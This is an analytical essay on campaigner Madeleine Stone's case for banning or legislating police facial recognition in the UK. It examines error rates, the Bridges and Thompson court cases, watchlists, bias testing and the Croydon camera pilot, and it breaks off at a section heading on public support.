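# Madeleine Stone's case for banning facial recognition in the UK or limiting it by statute

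## Who Madeleine Stone is and what Stone asks for

Madeleine Stone is a campaigner who spoke and lobbied on facial recognition for Big Brother Watch, a British civil liberties group. Facial recognition is software that compares an image of a face with stored images of known people and estimates how alike they are. British police forces use it to look for suspects in recorded footage and among people walking down the street, and no Act of Parliament deals specifically with that use. Stone argues that the technology should not be used at all. If a government insists on using it, she wants Parliament to pass an Act that sets out when the police may use it, what safeguards must apply, and who is responsible for mistakes.

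### Stone and Big Brother Watch

Stone's earliest known job at Big Brother Watch was Legal and Policy Officer. HuffPost's *Madeleine Stone*, an undated contributor page that lists no articles, gives her that title and says she worked on how emergency coronavirus measures affected rights and freedoms. She still had that job when she told ITV News that live facial recognition had no place in British policing, in a clip the group published by April 2024. By June 2025 she was Senior Advocacy Officer. In June 2026, Big Brother Watch's *Our team* page did not list her, and a search found no later job.

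The group is small. The same page lists seven staff, including the director, Silkie Carlo. Its board includes a life peer, Lord Strasburger, and a Conservative MP, Sir David Davis. In a briefing on an unrelated surveillance bill, Big Brother Watch (2024) called itself non-partisan and non-profit. Its lobbying includes a 2023 cross-party statement calling for a halt to facial recognition, as well as letters to individual police forces. Collings (2026), in *EFF and Civil Society Groups Call on Nottinghamshire Police to Halt Live*, describes one of these letters, in which eight organisations objected to Nottinghamshire's planned roll-out. The group also backs court cases, among them a challenge to the Metropolitan Police (the Met) by Shaun Thompson, a youth worker whom the cameras wrongly flagged. Its staff also stand near the cameras in Cardiff and London, watch whom officers stop, and offer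 legal help to people stopped by mistake. Stone's most vivid examples come from that work, including the case of a schoolboy whom the system misidentified. These examples show that mistaken stops happen, but not how often, because observers remember and report the bad ones.

Stone has made few public statements, and most are short. They include the ITV clip, a GB News interview from spring 2025, and a remark to the Guardian, which Big Brother Watch reproduced on 24 May in *Facial recognition subjecting innocent people to “lengthy and aggressive” police stops* (2025). The fullest is an interview with CIVICUS, an international alliance of civil society groups. The news agency IPS published it on 18 June 2025 as *Live Facial Recognition Treats Everyone as a Potential Suspect, Undermining Privacy* (2025). A search found no evidence by Stone to parliamentary committees; Carlo was Big Brother Watch's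 witness before the Joint Committee on Human Rights.

Most of the group's briefings and press releases have no personal byline, and they often quote spokespeople other than Stone. Stone may well have drafted some of them, as advocacy officers do, but an outsider cannot tell which. A claim in an unsigned briefing is therefore the group's, and readers can learn what Stone personally thinks only from the handful of interviews.

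### How a face becomes a match

All police facial recognition uses one process, described in a 2026 briefing from POST, Parliament's science and technology research office. Software finds a face in an image and turns its features into a list of numbers called a template. It then compares this template with stored ones and gives each pair a similarity score. The police choose a threshold between 0 and 1 (0.6 in some live systems), and the system ignores any score below it.

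Stone told CIVICUS that the software measures distances between facial features and produces a pattern "as distinctive as a fingerprint". That description is adequate as a first picture but dated. Policing Insight explains that current systems use deep neural networks, layered programs that learn from example faces how to turn a face into numbers. The fingerprint comparison also overstates how certain a match is. A score of 0.7 measures how alike two images are, and doesn't mean there is a 70 per cent chance that they show the same person. A higher threshold for declaring a match flags fewer strangers but misses more wanted people.

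Stone distinguishes one-to-one matching, which checks a face against a single image such as an ID photo, from one-to-many matching, which searches for it in a whole database. Police searches are nearly always one-to-many, and the chance of error grows with the number of faces searched. If each comparison has a tiny chance *p* of a false match, a face compared with *N* stored faces has a chance of roughly *N* × *p* of at least one false match, as long as *N* × *p* is small. With 10,000 faces on the list, the risk is about ten thousand times the one-to-one risk.

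False alerts from the Met's live cameras are rare. POST reports 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, of which ten were false. It gives the false positive rate as 0.0003 per cent, which is the share of all the people scanned and describes the risk to a passer-by. An officer who receives an alert should instead consider the share of alerts that are false, which is about 0.5 per cent, or one in 208.

The same alerts led to 962 arrests, so more than half ended without one. This fits Stone's remark to CIVICUS that over half of the people stopped are not wanted for arrest. Those alerts were not necessarily mistakes, because police also use the cameras to check on people under legal restrictions. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, officers used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them for breaching their conditions, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police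 using facial recognition technology* (2026).

### Three police uses

Retrospective facial recognition compares a stored image, such as a CCTV still, with a police database after the event. All forces in England and Wales use it, according to the Home Office guide *Police use of facial recognition*. The software returns the most similar custody photographs, a trained operator reviews them, and an investigator decides what to do next. In *The rise of facial recognition policing*, Wilding (2026) reports that the database holds more than 19 million custody images and describes a case in which the human checks failed. In January 2026 police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer in Southampton, for a burglary in Milton Keynes, a town he had never visited, and held him for ten hours. His photograph was in the database because of a 2021 arrest that had ended without charge.

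In live facial recognition, cameras on a van or a lamp post scan every passing face and compare it at once with a watchlist, the set of faces the system searches for. If a similarity score clears the threshold, officers nearby get an alert and decide whether to stop the person. If nothing matches, the system deletes the scan.

Police draw up the watchlist, mostly from custody photographs of people wanted by the police or the courts, and who is on it matters as much as how well the cameras work. The Met says it makes an intelligence-led assessment of threat, harm and risk before each deployment. But senior officers told a House of Lords committee in December 2023 that they choose images by the crime category attached to the photograph, without assessing the threat each person poses in that setting, according to Computer Weekly's *Met Police to deploy permanent facial recognition tech in Croydon*.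 Wilding found hundreds of children on watchlists, some as young as 12. Big Brother Watch's *Unprecedented Expansion of Facial Recognition Is “Worrying for Democracy”* (2025) adds that the lists can include victims of crime, and that protesters not wanted for any offence have appeared on them.

In operator-initiated facial recognition, an officer photographs a person with a phone app and checks the face against a database on the spot. According to POST, its main purpose is to identify someone who cannot or will not give a name. South Wales and Gwent police use it, and Liberty Investigates' *Police expand use of facial recognition apps* reports a Merseyside pilot on 125 officers' phones. In November 2026 the Met was trialling it with 100 officers. Well before the London trial, Stone worried that it would let police carry out biometric identity checks at will. Big Brother Watch (2026) made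 the same complaint about the Met, arguing that people in Britain do not generally have to identify themselves to an officer.

### How much the police use it

When Stone spoke to CIVICUS in June 2025, she counted eight forces in England and Wales using facial recognition of this kind. By March 2026, POST counted 13 of the 43 forces with live systems. The number may be higher now. In June 2026, the civil liberties monitoring group Statewatch reported that at least four English forces had used live cameras for the first time within six months. The government has since put £11 million into tripling the number of live facial recognition vans.

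Live cameras scanned 8.6 million faces in 2025, by Wilding's figures, up from 4.7 million the year before. These totals can count the same person more than once, because the system deletes every unmatched face and so cannot identify repeat scans. Retrospective searches run at more than 25,000 a month.

Fixed cameras are the newest part of this. According to Computer Weekly's *Met claims success for permanent facial recognition in Croydon*, the Met attached 15 of them to street furniture in Croydon, south London, in October 2025 and said it would switch them on only when officers were present. The force disputes the word "permanent" and calls the scheme a temporary pilot. Over six months the scheme led to 173 arrests, and the Met reported a 10.5 per cent fall in local crime against the previous year. The arrests are solid evidence that the cameras find wanted people, but the fall in crime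 is much weaker evidence that they reduce crime, because a year-on-year comparison cannot separate their effect from everything else that changed. Wilding looked into an earlier Met claim of a 12 per cent fall and found that crime had risen in one of the areas right beside the cameras and in three of the six neighbouring wards.

The Met is expanding the scheme anyway. In *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots*, the Metropolitan Police promises static cameras across the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, which officers can move as crime moves. Oxford Street was due to get its cameras in December, according to *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026) in Crow's Nest, a newsletter on surveillance.

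Stone had opposed the Croydon cameras before they went up. In GB News' *'Lives can be ruined!' Big Brother watch blasts security cameras*, she agreed that policing in London was "broken", with 999 calls unanswered and crimes uninvestigated, and argued that the police should fix these problems before using mass surveillance. Her argument here is about priorities, not whether the cameras catch people, and a chief constable could fairly reply that a force can fix these problems and use the cameras at the same time.

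### No use at all, or an Act of Parliament

In her CIVICUS interview, Stone says that "this technology shouldn't be used at all". If a government thinks there is a case for it in policing, she says, it would need primary legislation, meaning an Act of Parliament, to set "usage parameters, safeguards and accountability mechanisms". Codes of practice would not be enough. She points out that each force currently makes its own rules on where the cameras go and who is on the watchlist. She looks to the EU's AI Act for what the legislation should contain, and asks for a judge's approval before use, watchlists limited to people suspected of serious crimes, and no use of matches as evidence in court.

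It is not quite clear how much the first step would cover. Read literally, "this technology" includes retrospective searches, which are now routine detective work in every force. But nearly all of Stone's arguments against facial recognition, in this interview and elsewhere, are about live cameras, so they support a ban limited to live use.

Some of Stone's arguments support strict legal limits at least as much as a ban. She argues that the software is less accurate for women and people of colour, and that even a perfect algorithm would discriminate if police filled the watchlist with black suspects. Both are serious problems, but an Act could require independent testing and restrict who goes on the watchlist. She also argues that people will stay away from protests if cameras can identify them in the crowd, and cites police use of live cameras at demonstrations against arms fairs and during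 the King's coronation. An Act could also forbid police from using live facial recognition at protests.

Stone says that in a free society suspicion should come before surveillance, and she objects that live facial recognition checks everyone in order to find a few. Legal limits cannot meet this objection, as they might her others, because a live camera has to scan everybody to work. She compares the scans to police stopping every passer-by for DNA or fingerprints. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because a scan takes none of the passer-by's time and the police delete it at once if nothing matches. Whether to ban the technology then depends on whether being checked without cause is itself a wrong, or becomes one only when it has further consequences. Stone thinks it is itself a wrong, but someone who disagrees can accept most of her evidence and still support regulation rather than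 a ban.

Campaigners and ministers often fail to distinguish between three demands in this debate: a ban, a moratorium (a temporary stop) and statutory limits. Suppose a police force plans to park a live facial recognition van outside a railway station tomorrow, with a watchlist that runs from murder suspects to people wanted for shoplifting. A ban would stop the van from going out unless Parliament later reversed the ban. A moratorium would also stop it tomorrow, but the force could keep the equipment and wait for a law or a review. Statutory limits would let the van go out, but under the limits Stone proposes, the force would have to take the people wanted for shoplifting off the watchlist and get a judge's approval before switching on the cameras.

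A moratorium is the easiest of these to get because it needs no Act. Police forces can simply stop, and Wilding recounts that they did so for nearly two years after a Court of Appeal defeat in 2020. A moratorium is also what Big Brother Watch usually asks for in public. The group's *Fixed facial recognition cameras in London* (2025) called for a halt to all live use across the UK until legislative safeguards exist. In its November 2026 statement on the Met's handheld trial, the group asked police to halt only "new deployments", but it wanted a law to decide "if, and how" they use the technology, which keeps a ban possible. People who want the cameras gone for good and people who only want rules for them can both support a moratorium, so it is a useful demand for a group that works across parties.

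## The argument that police lack a clear legal basis

Stone's demand for an Act of Parliament rests on a claim about the law as it stands. When CIVICUS asked her what legal oversight of facial recognition exists, she answered "None", in the interview that IPS published. Her explanation there, together with what her group has written elsewhere, amounts to a four-step argument:

1. No Act of Parliament mentions police facial recognition.
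2. The police therefore rely on common law powers, which come from court decisions and custom, to prevent crime.
3. Each force writes its own rules and safeguards.
4. So a highly intrusive search depends on the discretion of the police who carry it out.

Nobody disputes that the UK has no Act dedicated to facial recognition. Big Brother Watch's *Submission to UK Government Consultation on a new legal framework* describes a "patchwork" of human rights, data protection and equality law, none of it written with facial recognition in mind. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the first court challenge to live facial recognition, the Court of Appeal did point to one official document that mentions the technology, the Surveillance Camera Code of Practice. The Home Secretary issued the code in 2013 under the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012. Under the code, police must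 be able to justify any use of facial recognition, and a human must step in before a decision that harms someone. But forces only have to "have regard" to the code, and breaking it does not in itself expose them to legal action.

Stone calls the common law powers vague, which is fair. They allow the police to obtain and store information to keep public order and to prevent and detect crime. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that these powers covered records of a peace campaigner's attendance at protests, though the European Court of Human Rights later found those records disproportionate. The powers do not cover intrusive methods such as entering private property. In 2019 the Divisional Court, which heard the Bridges case before it went to appeal, held that they do cover scanning faces in public. No higher court has ruled on that point, because Edward Bridges did not contest it on appeal and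 neither did the claimants in the later case against the Met.

Stone's complaint that each force makes its own rules is less true than it was. Pinsent Masons' *Facial recognition ruling opens door to wider police deployment* explains that the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, issued national guidance on live facial recognition after the Bridges appeal. But forces still write their own policies, and Stone adds that they use different algorithms, some more accurate than others.

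Stone's group, Big Brother Watch, points out that specific legislation governs what police do with DNA and fingerprints, but nothing equivalent governs facial recognition, although a face template can also identify a person. This gap looks worse because, as the Court of Appeal noted, police can collect face data, unlike DNA and fingerprints, on a mass scale without people's co-operation or knowledge.

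### Why "law" need not mean an Act

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life, and the Human Rights Act 1998 requires the police to respect it. They may interfere with private life only if the interference is "in accordance with the law", pursues a legitimate aim and is necessary in a democratic society. Nearly all the litigation over live facial recognition has been about the first of these conditions.

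"Law" here covers more than Acts of Parliament. Under the Court of Appeal's test, a measure needs some basis in domestic law, and people must be able to find the rules, understand them and foresee their consequences. The rules must also limit officials' discretion so that they cannot use the power simply as they wish. A code or a published police policy can meet these conditions if it operates within a framework of law and there is an effective way to enforce it. The judges cited a European case in which a high-security hospital's own written policy was clear enough to govern when staff could seclude patients.

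The more intrusive the measure, the more precise the rules have to be. Bridges' lawyers relied on a European judgment against the UK over police retention of DNA and fingerprints from people who had never been convicted. South Wales Police compared its cameras to ordinary photography and CCTV. The court placed live facial recognition between the two because the technology was new and automated, it processed sensitive data, and most of the people it scanned were of no interest to the police. But the DNA case was about keeping data, and South Wales Police deleted unmatched faces almost immediately.

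Big Brother Watch's comparison therefore shows that Parliament has treated similar kinds of data inconsistently, but not that human rights law requires the same treatment for all of them. An Act would not guarantee protection either. The UK lost the DNA case even though an Act authorised the police to keep the samples indefinitely, whatever the offence.

### Why South Wales Police lost

Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, said he had twice come within range of the force's cameras in Cardiff, on a shopping street in December 2017 and at a protest outside a defence exhibition in March 2018. One of the watchlists for the shopping street held 536 suspects, in effect everyone suspected of a crime in the force's area. The Divisional Court dismissed his claim in 2019. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal allowed three of his five grounds of appeal.

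He succeeded mainly in arguing that the force's use of the cameras was not "in accordance with the law". The force's documents allowed officers to search for "persons where intelligence is required", which the judges thought could cover anyone of interest to the police. The documents also described where the force had already used the cameras, including music and sporting events and indoor arenas, but did not limit where it could use them next. This left individual officers with too much discretion over whom to look for and where.

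Bridges therefore won under data protection law too. It required the force to assess the risks to people's rights, and the force's assessment had wrongly assumed that the cameras complied with Article 8. He also won under the public sector equality duty, which obliges public bodies to consider how their policies might discriminate. South Wales Police had never checked whether its software was biased by race or sex, and the manufacturer would not release the details needed for a test. The court ruled that the force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased, but did not find that it was.

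Bridges lost on whether an internal policy document met data protection standards, largely because both deployments came before the Data Protection Act 2018 took effect. He also lost on proportionality, which is awkward for Stone because her most basic objection to live cameras is that they check everyone. The judges did not strictly need to decide proportionality, but they agreed that the scans had a negligible effect on Bridges and said that a negligible effect does not become weightier because other people experience it too. Stone could reply that this ruling covered only two deployments, and the judges did accept that a challenge to a general policy might require a court to weigh the effect on everybody.

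The court did not require new legislation. It said it was not for judges to decide whether the missing rules should be in a national code or in each force's own policy, though it thought some consistency between forces might be prudent. The only remedy was a declaration that South Wales Police had acted unlawfully. The force could fix the main fault by writing a better policy.

### Why the Met won

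On 23 February 2024 the Met's cameras near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson to a picture of his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers questioned Thompson, asked him to prove his identity and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints, according to the official summary of the High Court's judgment in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2026). Big Brother Watch's *Met Police face major legal challenge over use of live facial recognition* says officers held him for almost 30 minutes, although he showed them several identity documents. Its *Facial recognition fight* says the Met later paid him a settlement.

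Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the group's director, began their case in May 2024. They claimed breaches of Article 8 and of Articles 10 and 11, which protect freedom of expression and assembly. Carlo said she had avoided protests and public events because of the cameras. Like Bridges' main ground, all the claims depended on whether police rules, in this case the Met's, were clear enough and limited officers' discretion enough to count as law.

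The case was much narrower than the campaign around it. The claimants did not argue that live facial recognition is unlawful in principle, that the police lack the power to use it, or that the Met's policy is disproportionate. The court also did not examine the rules in force when officers stopped Thompson. After the case began, the Met reviewed its policy and accepted that parts of it were not "clearly expressed". In September 2024 it adopted a new policy that, according to Big Brother Watch, no longer allowed officers to add people to a watchlist as victims, as associates of someone already listed, or as people at "risk of harm". The claimants had therefore won tighter rules before any judge ruled, but the new policy was harder to challenge.

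The Equality and Human Rights Commission, Britain's equality regulator, made legal arguments in the case without being one of the parties. It argued that the Met's use of the technology was incompatible with human rights, according to Big Brother Watch. The court's two judges found the new policy compatible with human rights and dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026.

The High Court found that the Met's policy clearly limits why, where and against whom it may use the cameras. The policy permits their use at crime or missing-person hotspots, to protect major events and important sites, and where specific intelligence suggests that a wanted person will turn up. For crime hotspots, it lists five categories of people who can go on the watchlist, tied to particular offences or court orders. Senior officers must authorise each deployment after an assessment of whether it is proportionate, including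 whether it might deter people from protesting.

The fiercest argument was about hotspots. Page (2026) explains in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the Met divides London into hexagons and scores each one on three years of crime data. Hexagons that score in the top quarter for their local police command count as hotspots. The Met also uses "operational experience", which the claimants called too subjective. The judges took the phrase to mean the force's collective, evidence-based knowledge rather than an individual officer's hunch.

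Big Brother Watch says that this definition lets the Met use the cameras across most of London, and the claimants offered expert reports on the policy's geographical reach. The judges refused to admit the reports because the breadth of a power does not determine whether the rules governing it are clear. They were right on the law, but their decision shows how little the "in accordance with the law" test can help Stone. Ranking hexagons within each command is a clear rule, but it will mark about a quarter of them as hotspots however little crime there is. Whether the police should scan faces in so many places is a question of proportionality, which the claimants did not raise.

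Page lists other questions the case left open. The court did not consider whether the Met's use of the cameras was necessary. The claimants raised the risk that the Met would send the cameras disproportionately to areas where many people from ethnic minorities live, but they brought no claim under the equality duty. The judges also declined to consider how far the policy could apply to permanent cameras such as those in Croydon, calling this "speculation", though the Croydon cameras had been up for six months by then.

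Thompson intends to appeal. In Big Brother Watch's *Responding to live facial recognition judgment*, Carlo says the appeal will try to limit live facial recognition to the most serious cases. An appeal on the same grounds seems unlikely to achieve this, because a win would require the Met to write clearer rules but not necessarily stricter ones. The group was still raising money when it published *Facial recognition fight is NOT over* (2026) on 30 April, and no decision on permission to appeal has become public since.

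### Is there really no legal oversight?

Stone's "None" is wrong if taken literally. In the same interview, she says her group supports Thompson's human rights case, which could not exist if no law applied. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, police who scan the public's faces must generally show that doing so is "strictly necessary" for law enforcement, keep a suitable policy document and assess the risks to people's rights. The Information Commissioner, the data protection regulator, can enforce these duties. Police must also comply with the Human Rights Act and the equality duty. South Wales Police lost under data protection, equality and human rights law in a single judgment.

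Her argument is stronger if she means that nobody has the specific job of controlling facial recognition. Big Brother Watch argues that the Information Commissioner steps in only after the event and has so far been ineffective. The Surveillance Camera Commissioner, whose job was to promote the 2013 code, had no enforcement powers when the Court of Appeal described the role. That leaves much of the enforcement to people who are willing to sue and can afford to, and many of those scanned never know it. South Wales Police put up notices and handed out leaflets, yet the judges thought it reasonable to suppose that many passers-by were unaware of the scans. The Ryder Review, an independent review led by the barrister Matthew Ryder for the Ada Lovelace Institute, examined the law on biometric data in 2022. According to Big Brother Watch, it also found the existing law not fit for purpose.

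Asress Gikay, who teaches law at Brunel University of London, is more optimistic about existing law. In *Regulating Use by Law Enforcement Authorities of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2023), Gikay argues that most of it is adequate and that lawmakers should adjust the rest step by step, in response to evidence of actual harm. Gikay proposes national rules on watchlists, limits on the time, place and context of deployments, and better transparency. Regulations or local police policies could make these changes without a new Act.

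Later events have weakened two of the article's reassurances. Gikay wrote that human rights law would stop police from building lasting camera networks that they could switch on at will, but the Met has since put up its Croydon cameras. Gikay also wrote that no alarming wrongful arrests had come to light in the UK, and police have since arrested Alvi Choudhury by mistake.

Gikay has since moved towards supporting legislation. *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework* (Gikay, 2026) recommends an Act containing general rules, key safeguards and oversight, with regulations and codes to fill in the detail. Gikay still opposes bans and moratoriums, arguing that they take an effective tool away from the police and prevent anyone from gathering the evidence needed to write good rules. Gikay and Stone now agree that Parliament should legislate but disagree about how much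 it should forbid.

### Unlawful, unclear or never approved

To say that police lack a clear legal basis can mean that their use of facial recognition is unlawful, that the law is unclear, or that Parliament never approved it. The first claim is the weakest. Unless an appeal succeeds, the Met's live facial recognition policy satisfies the "in accordance with the law" test, so a campaigner would be wrong to call police use illegal without qualification. Narrower claims of unlawfulness are still possible, because another force's policy might be as loose as the one in South Wales was, and a court could still find a particular deployment disproportionate or discriminatory. Neither the Met case nor the South Wales case dealt with retrospective searches or phone apps.

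The High Court found the Met's policy clear enough in April 2026, so lack of clarity is now a weak reason to take the Met to court. But someone who wants to know when the police may scan their face has to read that policy alongside several Acts, a code of practice and national guidance, and another force's policy if they travel to Cardiff. This is a good reason for Parliament to tidy up the law.

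Stone's complaint that Parliament never approved the technology is almost entirely right. The closest it has come was when both Houses approved the Surveillance Camera Code, which has a few lines on facial recognition. It has never passed an Act that says whether police may scan crowds or whom they may look for, though ministers now plan to legislate. The High Court could not give that approval in Parliament's place, because its job was to decide whether the Met had acted within the law, and it said expressly that it was not judging the technology's merits. The lack of parliamentary approval is Stone's best argument for an Act, and it would hold even if every force had a lawful policy. But it does not support a ban, since Parliament could debate the cameras at length and then approve them.

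## The call for a halt and the MPs and peers who backed it

An Act approving live facial recognition cameras would address Stone's complaint about Parliament, but not the objections about suspicion, protest and biased watchlists she raised in the interview IPS published.

### Suspicion before surveillance

In a Commons debate in November 2024, the Labour MP Bell Ribeiro-Addy used Stone's comparison of facial recognition with fingerprint and DNA checks, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs hold first ever debate on live facial recognition* (2024). She argued that people would not accept fingerprint checks in the street and asked why they should accept face scans.

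Police can scan far more faces than they can check fingerprints, because a scan doesn't require stopping anyone. The Met scans more than three million faces a year, which no force could do if it had to stop each person. Cameras can also scan people without their knowledge, as the Green MP Siân Berry pointed out in the same debate.

The comparison with fingerprinting is weaker on what the police learn, because a fingerprint check usually aims to establish who someone is, while a live scan that finds no match shows only that the face does not closely resemble anyone on the watchlist. Iqbal Mohammed, an independent MP, doubted promises to delete scans that find no match and pointed out that Google had stored data from a browser mode it presented as private.

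Automatic number plate recognition is a closer parallel. Its cameras check every passing plate against a list, and Britain has used them for decades without requiring suspicion of each driver. Anyone who accepts those cameras needs a reason to treat faces differently, and a fairly good one is that people can leave a car at home but not a face. The Conservative MP David Davis drew a different lesson from the system, telling MPs that the police introduced it to track IRA terrorists travelling from Liverpool to London and then used it for a dozen other purposes without Parliament's approval.

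Stone also says live cameras erode the presumption of innocence. The Labour MP Dawn Butler similarly argued that a person the system flags has to prove their innocence. In Parallel Parliament's *Facial Recognition* (2024), which reproduces parts of the debate, the Conservative Chris Philp replies that an alert only gives officers a reason to check someone's identity and could not secure a conviction. Philp is right about trials, but Butler has a point about street stops, since Shaun Thompson had to persuade officers that he was not the man they wanted.

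### Protests and watchlists

Stone argues that cameras keep people away from protests because they remove the anonymity that makes a protester part of a collective instead of an isolated dissenter. This is plausible, but she gives no figure for how many people stay away.

Stone says British police have used live facial recognition cameras at arms fairs, the coronation and environmental protests at Formula One events. Statewatch described a 2026 deployment as the first at a protest, which seems to contradict her, though the Bridges case supports her on arms fairs, at least. Statewatch also points out that police routinely film demonstrations and may run the footage through retrospective facial recognition software, so switching off the live cameras would not restore protesters' anonymity. Stone's argument is about live use, but it needs a limit on retrospective searches too.

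Stone's argument about watchlists applies even if the software makes no mistakes. Suppose 10,000 people from each of two groups walk past a camera, and 20 people in each group have committed similar offences. Police have watched the first group more closely, so their watchlist includes 16 of its offenders and only four from the second. A flawless system will flag 16 people from the first group and four from the second. Stone adds that these results then appear to justify the police's focus on the first group, so they continue it.

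The premise has some support. Butler told MPs that police are eight times more likely to stop and search black men than white men. Stone also says the Met sends its facial recognition vans to poorer areas where more people of colour live. The Met says it sends them to crime hotspots, which can also be in those areas.

But the argument would apply to any method of finding wanted people, including an officer with a list of names. It is an objection to biased policing, which live cameras can make worse by letting officers act on the list much faster. Even an Act that restricted watchlists to serious offences could not correct earlier decisions about whom to investigate.

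### Two error rates

In May 2023 Big Brother Watch reported in *New report says Government should “urgently stop live facial recognition”* (2023) that 89 per cent of the matches made by the Met's and South Wales Police's live systems had been wrong since the forces introduced them. The Met advertises an error rate of 0.0003 per cent. The two figures cover different periods and use different denominators.

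The Met calculates its false alert rate as a share of all the faces scanned. Big Brother Watch's 89 per cent should instead be compared with the share of alerts that were false. *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (Jacques, 2025) puts that share at 0.48 per cent for September 2024 to September 2025, the Met's latest reporting year.

South West Londoner's *Live facial recognition* reports that, on the same measure, false alerts fell from 87.5 per cent of the Met's alerts in 2020 to 0.56 per cent in 2025. The 89 per cent was an average over every alert since the first trials, so even if it was correct in 2023, it is little guide to the accuracy of a camera in use today. Big Brother Watch acknowledged at the time that accuracy was improving.

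The police figure has a different weakness, which is that it would be tiny even if the system were useless. If all 2,077 of the Met's alerts had been false, the error rate per face would still have been only 0.07 per cent. The British Transport Police had a similar result when they tried live cameras at London stations. By June 2026 they had scanned over 330,000 faces and received one alert, which was false, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). Sussex Police has had no false alerts, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*.

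| Force | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | False alerts per face | False alerts per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met, September 2024 to September 2025 | over 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | 0.0003% | 0.48% |
| British Transport Police, to June 2026 | over 330,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.0003% | 100% |
| Sussex Police | 180,000 | 61 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The Met and the British Transport Police have the same error rate per face scanned, although almost all of the Met's alerts were right and the transport police's only alert was wrong. One alert is too few to judge a system by. Sussex's 61 correct alerts in a row are not conclusive either, because such a run would not be surprising even if the system's true error rate were 3 or 4 per cent of alerts. Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that the stations trial went on to scan more than 500,000 faces, at a cost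 of £320,000, without leading directly to any arrests.

Philp mixed the two measures in the 2024 debate. He said that about 70 per cent of physical stops and searches find nothing, put the "equivalent figure" for live facial recognition at 0.02 per cent, and concluded that the cameras were 4,500 times less likely to lead to an improper stop (the division gives 3,500). But 70 per cent is a share of people searched, while an error rate as low as 0.02 per cent makes sense only as a share of faces scanned. Arrests offer a fairer comparison. The Met made 962 arrests from its 2,077 alerts, a rate of 46 per cent, which is higher than the 25 to 30 per cent of searches that Philp counted as successful, but less than twice as high.

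Neither error rate covers the wanted people the cameras missed or what a mistake is like for the person flagged. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) says that of the ten people falsely flagged in its reporting year, officers did not stop four, spoke to the other six for under five minutes each, and arrested none. Thompson's much longer stop was in February 2024, before that year began.

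### Tests for bias

A 2023 study by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, is the main independent test of bias in the live facial recognition system that the Met and South Wales Police use. The two forces commissioned the laboratory to test NEC's Neoface V4 software under operational conditions in three kinds of police use, and to look for differences by race, age and sex.

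Philp told MPs that the laboratory had found no statistically significant racial bias. Big Brother Watch said the same study had found significant racial bias in the software at most of the settings tested. Both descriptions can be accurate because the result depends on the threshold for an alert. The laboratory found that the forces could achieve "equitable" results across gender and ethnicity at a threshold of 0.6, but it found bias at lower settings.

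Even the result at 0.6 does not prove that the software treats everyone alike, because a high threshold produces few false matches to compare between groups, so a test can miss a real difference. The law also does not require police to keep the threshold at 0.6. Butler worried that a force disappointed by its results might lower it to 0.5 to get more alerts. Sir John Whittingdale, the Conservative who had secured the debate, thought police were generally using the recommended setting but agreed that nothing required them to.

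The Met's errors give some cause for concern. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* (2025) reports that eight of the ten people falsely flagged in 2024–25 were black. The Met replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether it is significant depends on what share of the people scanned were black. If half were, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten about once in 18 tries, which most statisticians would not call significant. If a quarter were, it would happen about once in 2,400. The make-up of the watchlist also matters, because software that confuses similar faces will flag more black passers-by if more of the faces on the list are black.

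A good result for NEC's software also does not show how other products perform. Police and the Home Office use algorithms from Cognitec and Idemia too, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. In November 2026 the Home Office announced that it had independently tested a new algorithm for retrospective searches, which forces can adopt from 2027, and called it "highly accurate and without bias". The announcement gives no error rates by race or sex, so it is hard to know how far to trust that description.

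### Arrests and crime in Croydon

The strongest evidence for keeping the cameras is the people they have helped police catch. Philp, who represents a Croydon seat, said weekly van deployments there had led to about 200 arrests in roughly nine months of 2024. One of those arrested was a man wanted for two rapes dating back to 2017. The fixed cameras that followed led to 173 arrests among more than 470,000 people who passed them, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026).

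Stone does not deny that the cameras find criminals. In July 2025, when the Met announced its 1,000th arrest using them, she said that criminals should be brought to justice but accused the force of "papering over the cracks of broken policing". Biometric Update's *London police mark 1000 arrests through live facial recognition* also reports the group's calculation that these arrests made up 0.15 per cent of all arrests in London over the period. The percentage is useful context for the police's publicity, but it is a poor measure of the cameras' value, because a few van crews will never make a large share of a big city's arrests and some of the people they arrested had evaded the police for years.

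Whether the cameras reduce crime is much less certain. Besides the 10.5 per cent fall in overall crime in Croydon, the Home Office reports a 21 per cent fall in offences linked to violence against women and girls. To show that the cameras caused either fall, the Met would need to estimate what would have happened without them, for instance by looking at similar town centres that had no cameras over the same months.

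It is hard to judge the pilot by comparing crime in Croydon before and after it. The Met picks crime hotspots for its cameras, and crime often falls anyway in places picked after a bad period. The vans had also been visiting Croydon before the pilot, so the Met was comparing one way of using live facial recognition with another. The new cameras were rarely on. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports 24 operations, and 173 arrests at one every 35 minutes take about 100 hours, or 2 per cent of the six months. Arresting prolific offenders or frightening others away might still have reduced crime when the cameras were off, but the published figures cannot show whether it did.

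The pilot is better evidence that fixed cameras are efficient. The Metropolitan Police's *100 arrests following new live facial recognition pilot in Croydon* says officers took, on average, less than half as long to locate wanted people with fixed cameras as with vans.

### What the public supports

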